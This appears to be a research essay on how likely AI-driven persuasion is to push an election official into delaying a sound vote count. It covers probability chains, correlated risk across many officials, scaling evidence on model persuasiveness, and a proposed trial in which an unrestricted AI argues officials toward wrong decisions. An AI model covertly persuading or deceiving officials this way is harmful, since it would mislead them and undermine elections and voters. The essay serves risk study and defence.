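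So a persuader who improves one link may weaken another. Hiding the argument in an assistant makes engagement almost certain, but in Kalla's experiment the shift was less than a tenth as large as in open debates. Multiplying the engagement rate of everyday assistants by the shift from open debates would give a figure that fits neither setting. Kalla's result is less reassuring about the administrator than about voters, though, because the hidden persuader may have had few chances to argue. Most people probably don't ask a chatbot about economic policy very often, while the administrator might ask hers about the count every day until the deadline.

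The values for action are the hardest to defend. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Discussing the choice with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person didn't change what they decided. An AI had raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, which fits the idea that people are harder to influence when more is at stake. But the lottery experiment had only about 140 people in each group and could have missed an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. It also tested advice, so it is weak evidence about an AI trying to get one particular answer.

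The two columns make more sense as two kinds of official than as the ends of a margin of error. An official who hopes the trailing candidate wins is more likely to reply, to believe the AI and to act on it, so all her values would be high. If nine officials in ten fit the low column and one in ten fits the high one, the average chance is about 0.85 percent, and nearly four fifths of it comes from the officials in the high column.

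The multiplication also leaves out threats and forged messages, which could cause a delay without changing the administrator's mind about the count. A determined attacker therefore poses a higher total risk than persuasion alone does.

### Many officials at once

If each of n officials has the same chance p of acting, and their decisions are independent, then

chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

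With p at 0.2 percent and 200 officials, the chance of persuading at least one is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33 percent. A delay in any county might be enough for a persuader who only wants to make an election look doubtful. Changing who wins usually requires persuading officials in particular counties, and persuading officials elsewhere wouldn't help.

A plan that needs several specific people is far less likely to work. Suppose the persuader needs at least five members of a nine-member board. If the chance of persuading each member is 0.2 percent, the chance of persuading enough of them is about four in a trillion. Even at 6.7 percent each, it is about 1 in 7,300.

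These figures depend heavily on the assumption that officials act independently. But officials may get legal advice from the same association, use the same AI system, or hear the same forged report about a brand of scanner. The table keeps each official's chance of acting at about 0.2 percent but varies how much of it comes from a shared cause. When the shared cause occurs, that chance rises to 50 percent for every official.

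| Source of the 0.2 percent | At least one of 200 acts | At least five of nine act |
|---|---|---|
| Separate causes only | 33% | 4 in a trillion |
| Half separate, half shared | 18% | 0.1% |
| A shared cause only | 0.4% | 0.2% |

A shared cause makes the successes happen together, so it is less likely that anyone acts but hundreds of millions of times more likely that a majority of the board does. The figure of four in a trillion is not reassuring, because any realistic chance of a shared cause is much larger.

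An AI system could become a shared cause if many officials relied on it. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* cites work by the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT as evidence that ministers use chatbots to organize their ideas. This shows how one company's model could be involved in several officials' thinking at once, though not that a chatbot changed a decision. In their comparison of AI with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. If all nine board members used the same assistant to summarize the evidence, one change to its instructions could affect all nine summaries.

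Approaching many people also makes discovery more likely. If each of the 200 officials had a 2 percent chance of reporting a suspicious message, the chance of at least one report would be about 98 percent. A warning could then reach the rest before their deadlines. The 33 percent figure is too high if the approaches are spread over several days and officials talk to one another.

### How much stronger models would matter

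Most published trials used models released between 2023 and 2025. Linch (2026) points out in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that research lags well behind the models, and that practical and ethical limits may keep experimenters from seeing everything a model can do.

Several results suggest that persuasion will keep improving. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that more capable models were more successful at changing people's opinions in experiments on nine controversial topics. Models instructed to argue with information moved opinion by an average of 10.6 points in the 2025 UK trials and by about 13.9 points in the 2026 comparison, which used mostly newer models. The newer models may explain only part of the increase, because debaters had chosen the 2026 issues as good ones to argue and the conversations were about five minutes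 longer.

A model's persuasiveness clearly depends on more than its general ability. In a November 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 percentage points and Grok 4 by 10.7, although both were leading models at the time. Developers' choices in finishing a model may explain some of the difference, as with the two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 trials. Hackenburg and colleagues think their method of training models for persuasion in those trials could also be made more effective. It chose the best of several replies written under one assigned strategy and never compared replies across strategies.

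The main evidence for a ceiling comes from single messages. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 24 models to write 720 messages on ten American political issues. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The researchers assumed that the largest, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, had at least 300 billion. They gave all the open models the same basic training in following instructions, so that differences in that training would not hide the effect of size. The 25,982 participants either read one message of about 200 words, written by a model or a person, or read no message, and then rated a policy.

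A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect rose with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters:

effect in points ≈ constant + 1.26 × ln(parameters)

Ten times as many parameters would therefore add about 2.9 points, but each tenfold increase costs far more than the last. Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus. No model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones.

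The researchers also tried other curves, and one that levels off fitted best. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would be only 1.25 points more persuasive. Extending the original formula gives gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result, the two curves had similar errors (1.40 and 1.47), although the flatter curve had a clearer advantage on other measures. The data therefore support estimates for models up to 300 billion parameters much better than forecasts for larger ones.

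It is also plausible that the curve levels off. Larger models may have been more persuasive mostly because they made fewer basic mistakes, and that source of improvement may have run out. The researchers scored each message on whether it was readable, on topic and on the correct side of the issue. Small models often failed these checks, while the largest already had perfect scores. After adjusting for these scores, the researchers found no clear link between size and persuasion. They treat this result as tentative because they hadn't planned the analysis and couldn't assign the scores at random.

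The ceiling may not apply to the administrator's case. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, an earlier version of the study, note that they hadn't trained any model to persuade and that size might matter more in a conversation. The effects of single messages also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points between messages but only 1.0 between models after adjusting for model size. A system that could predict which of its drafts would work might therefore gain more than one that was only larger. But some of the variation came from small models writing badly, so a leading model's drafts would vary less and it would gain less by choosing among them.

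Evidence from outside experiments also gives reason for caution about growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, we should be able to see its effects by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. Linch also gives real-world impact more weight than the experiments, and puts current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in a broad sense. Tadepalli's argument is good for elections, where a large effect would be hard to miss, but much weaker for a single official, because a successful private conversation might leave no public trace.

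A better model would mainly raise the chance that a conversation shifts the official's belief far enough. If that chance reached 1 and the other four links stayed the same, the low estimate would rise from 0.2 to 2 percent and the high one from 6.7 to about 22 percent. Any further increase would have to come from getting through to her more often, making the doubt last, or making her willing to accept the consequences.

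A small increase in the average shift can cause a proportionally larger increase in rare, big shifts. Suppose individual shifts follow a bell curve with an average of 9.4 points and a standard deviation of 15, and an official changes her decision only if she moves by 40. About 2.1 percent of people would move that far. Adding 3.2 points to the average, the increase predicted from the 2025 trials for a hundredfold increase in computing power, raises that share to about 3.4 percent. Large shifts therefore become nearly two thirds more common when the average rises by a third. On this evidence, it is reasonable to double the chance of a shift to allow for stronger models, which would raise the low estimate to 0.4 percent, but there is no evidence yet for multiplying it by ten.

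### A trial with officials

A better test would recruit current or recently retired election officials who agree months beforehand that an AI may try to mislead them. Each official would get a file on an imaginary county, with ballot totals, scanner logs, incident reports and the certification law. For one working week, messages about the county would arrive at unannounced times among the official's other email. The official would then have to certify the count, refuse, or ask for a review, and explain the decision to a panel of experienced colleagues.

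Half of the files should contain a real error. Otherwise, an official who ignored every AI message would get a perfect score, even though doing so would be harmful in a county where the count was wrong. The trial should measure how well officials distinguish files that contain a real error from those that don't.

In the treatment group, the AI would argue for the wrong decision. In the control group, it would answer questions about the file without taking a side, which would show how many officials make the wrong decision without being persuaded to. Some officials in each group would have a deputy who had read the records and could object. Researchers could randomize whether the deputy or the AI spoke last.

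The AI should be one of the strongest available, with several strategies to choose from and no safeguards that make it refuse. An AI that was weak or refused to persuade would make officials look harder to persuade than they are. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that most earlier work used policy topics and people in the United States and Britain, and didn't track how often models used manipulative tactics. The trial could help fill these gaps. Recording the tactics would show whether an official was persuaded by evidence, flattery or a false deadline.

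Telling officials about the AI in advance needn't invalidate the result. When *Just the facts* warned conspiracy believers that the AI would try to persuade them, the AI's effect was 1.8 points smaller, with an interval from 6.1 points smaller to 2.5 points larger. A warning months before the exercise would probably matter less than one just before a chat. But officials who volunteer for a study of manipulation may be unusually alert to it or unusually confident that they can resist it.

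Researchers should record each official's belief about the count before the messages start, after the last one, when the official signs, and a month later. They should also report how many officials crossed their own threshold for delaying, because that can't be worked out from the average shift.

### How many officials it would take

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

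The 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With a standard deviation of 25 points and an effect of 5 points, the study needs about 392 officials per group. Asking for the same rating beforehand reduces this number, because much of the difference between people already existed then. A correlation of 0.8 between the two ratings multiplies the required number by 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which brings it down to about 141 per group.

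Two groups of 141 would require 282 officials to finish the study. Kahn and colleagues recruited 236 cadets from a single military academy, and 954 of Denmark's 2,445 councillors answered a survey. But if a third of the officials dropped out before the last question, researchers would have to start with 423. At the Danish response rate, they would need to invite about 1,085. The response rate could be lower, because a week of messages takes much more of a busy official's time than a survey does. Officials in the same office may also discuss the exercise, which would make their answers less informative than those of strangers.

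The more realistic parts of the design need larger samples. If only 40 percent of officials replied to the AI, an effect of 5 points on those who replied would average 2 points across everyone assigned to it. Detecting that takes about 883 people per group, even when the analysis uses the earlier rating. Dropping the people who didn't reply would be a mistake, because they may be the hardest to persuade. Finding out whether a deputy changes the AI's effect by 5 points would take about 1,130 officials in total, four times as many as detecting a 5-point effect of the AI itself.

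No feasible trial could confirm a figure like 0.2 percent directly. If none of 141 officials delayed a sound count, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. At a rate of 0.2 percent, a trial would need nearly 1,500 officials in the treatment group to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one delay. The trial would be more useful for replacing the guesses in the table. For example, if the AI pushed 5 percent of the officials it engaged past their threshold, the low estimate would halve to 0.1 percent.

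### What researchers can't ethically do

Researchers can't test arguments on an official who is deciding a real election, even with her consent, because a mistake would harm voters and candidates. They also can't threaten a participant, offer her a bribe, use her private messages without permission, or impersonate her actual deputy. An attacker could do all of this, so the trial could understate the danger. It could also overstate the danger, because an official making decisions about an imaginary county doesn't risk prosecution. We don't know which error would be larger, and recruiting more officials wouldn't help us find out.

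A careful trial could come somewhat closer to real conditions. Officials could have to defend their decisions to people whose respect they value, and lose part of a bonus if they decide wrongly. They could agree to let the AI read a chosen set of their old work emails, which would test persuasion based on rich personal data without collecting any secretly. Retired officials could speak more freely about pressures that affected them in office, but they may be out of practice and no longer have a career at risk.

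Each official would need a full debrief straight after the decision, including a list of the AI's false claims and the records that disprove them. Costello and colleagues found that a correction could reverse the false beliefs their AI had created. The month-long follow-up should also check that no doubts about real elections remain, since an invented scanner fault could easily resemble a fault in equipment the officials use.

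The results would need protection too. A list of the officials who gave in would be useful to anyone who wanted to influence them, so researchers should destroy the link between names and answers. The conversations are also sensitive. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their 2026 transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy, partly because conversations labelled with how much they persuaded people could help someone train a more persuasive model.
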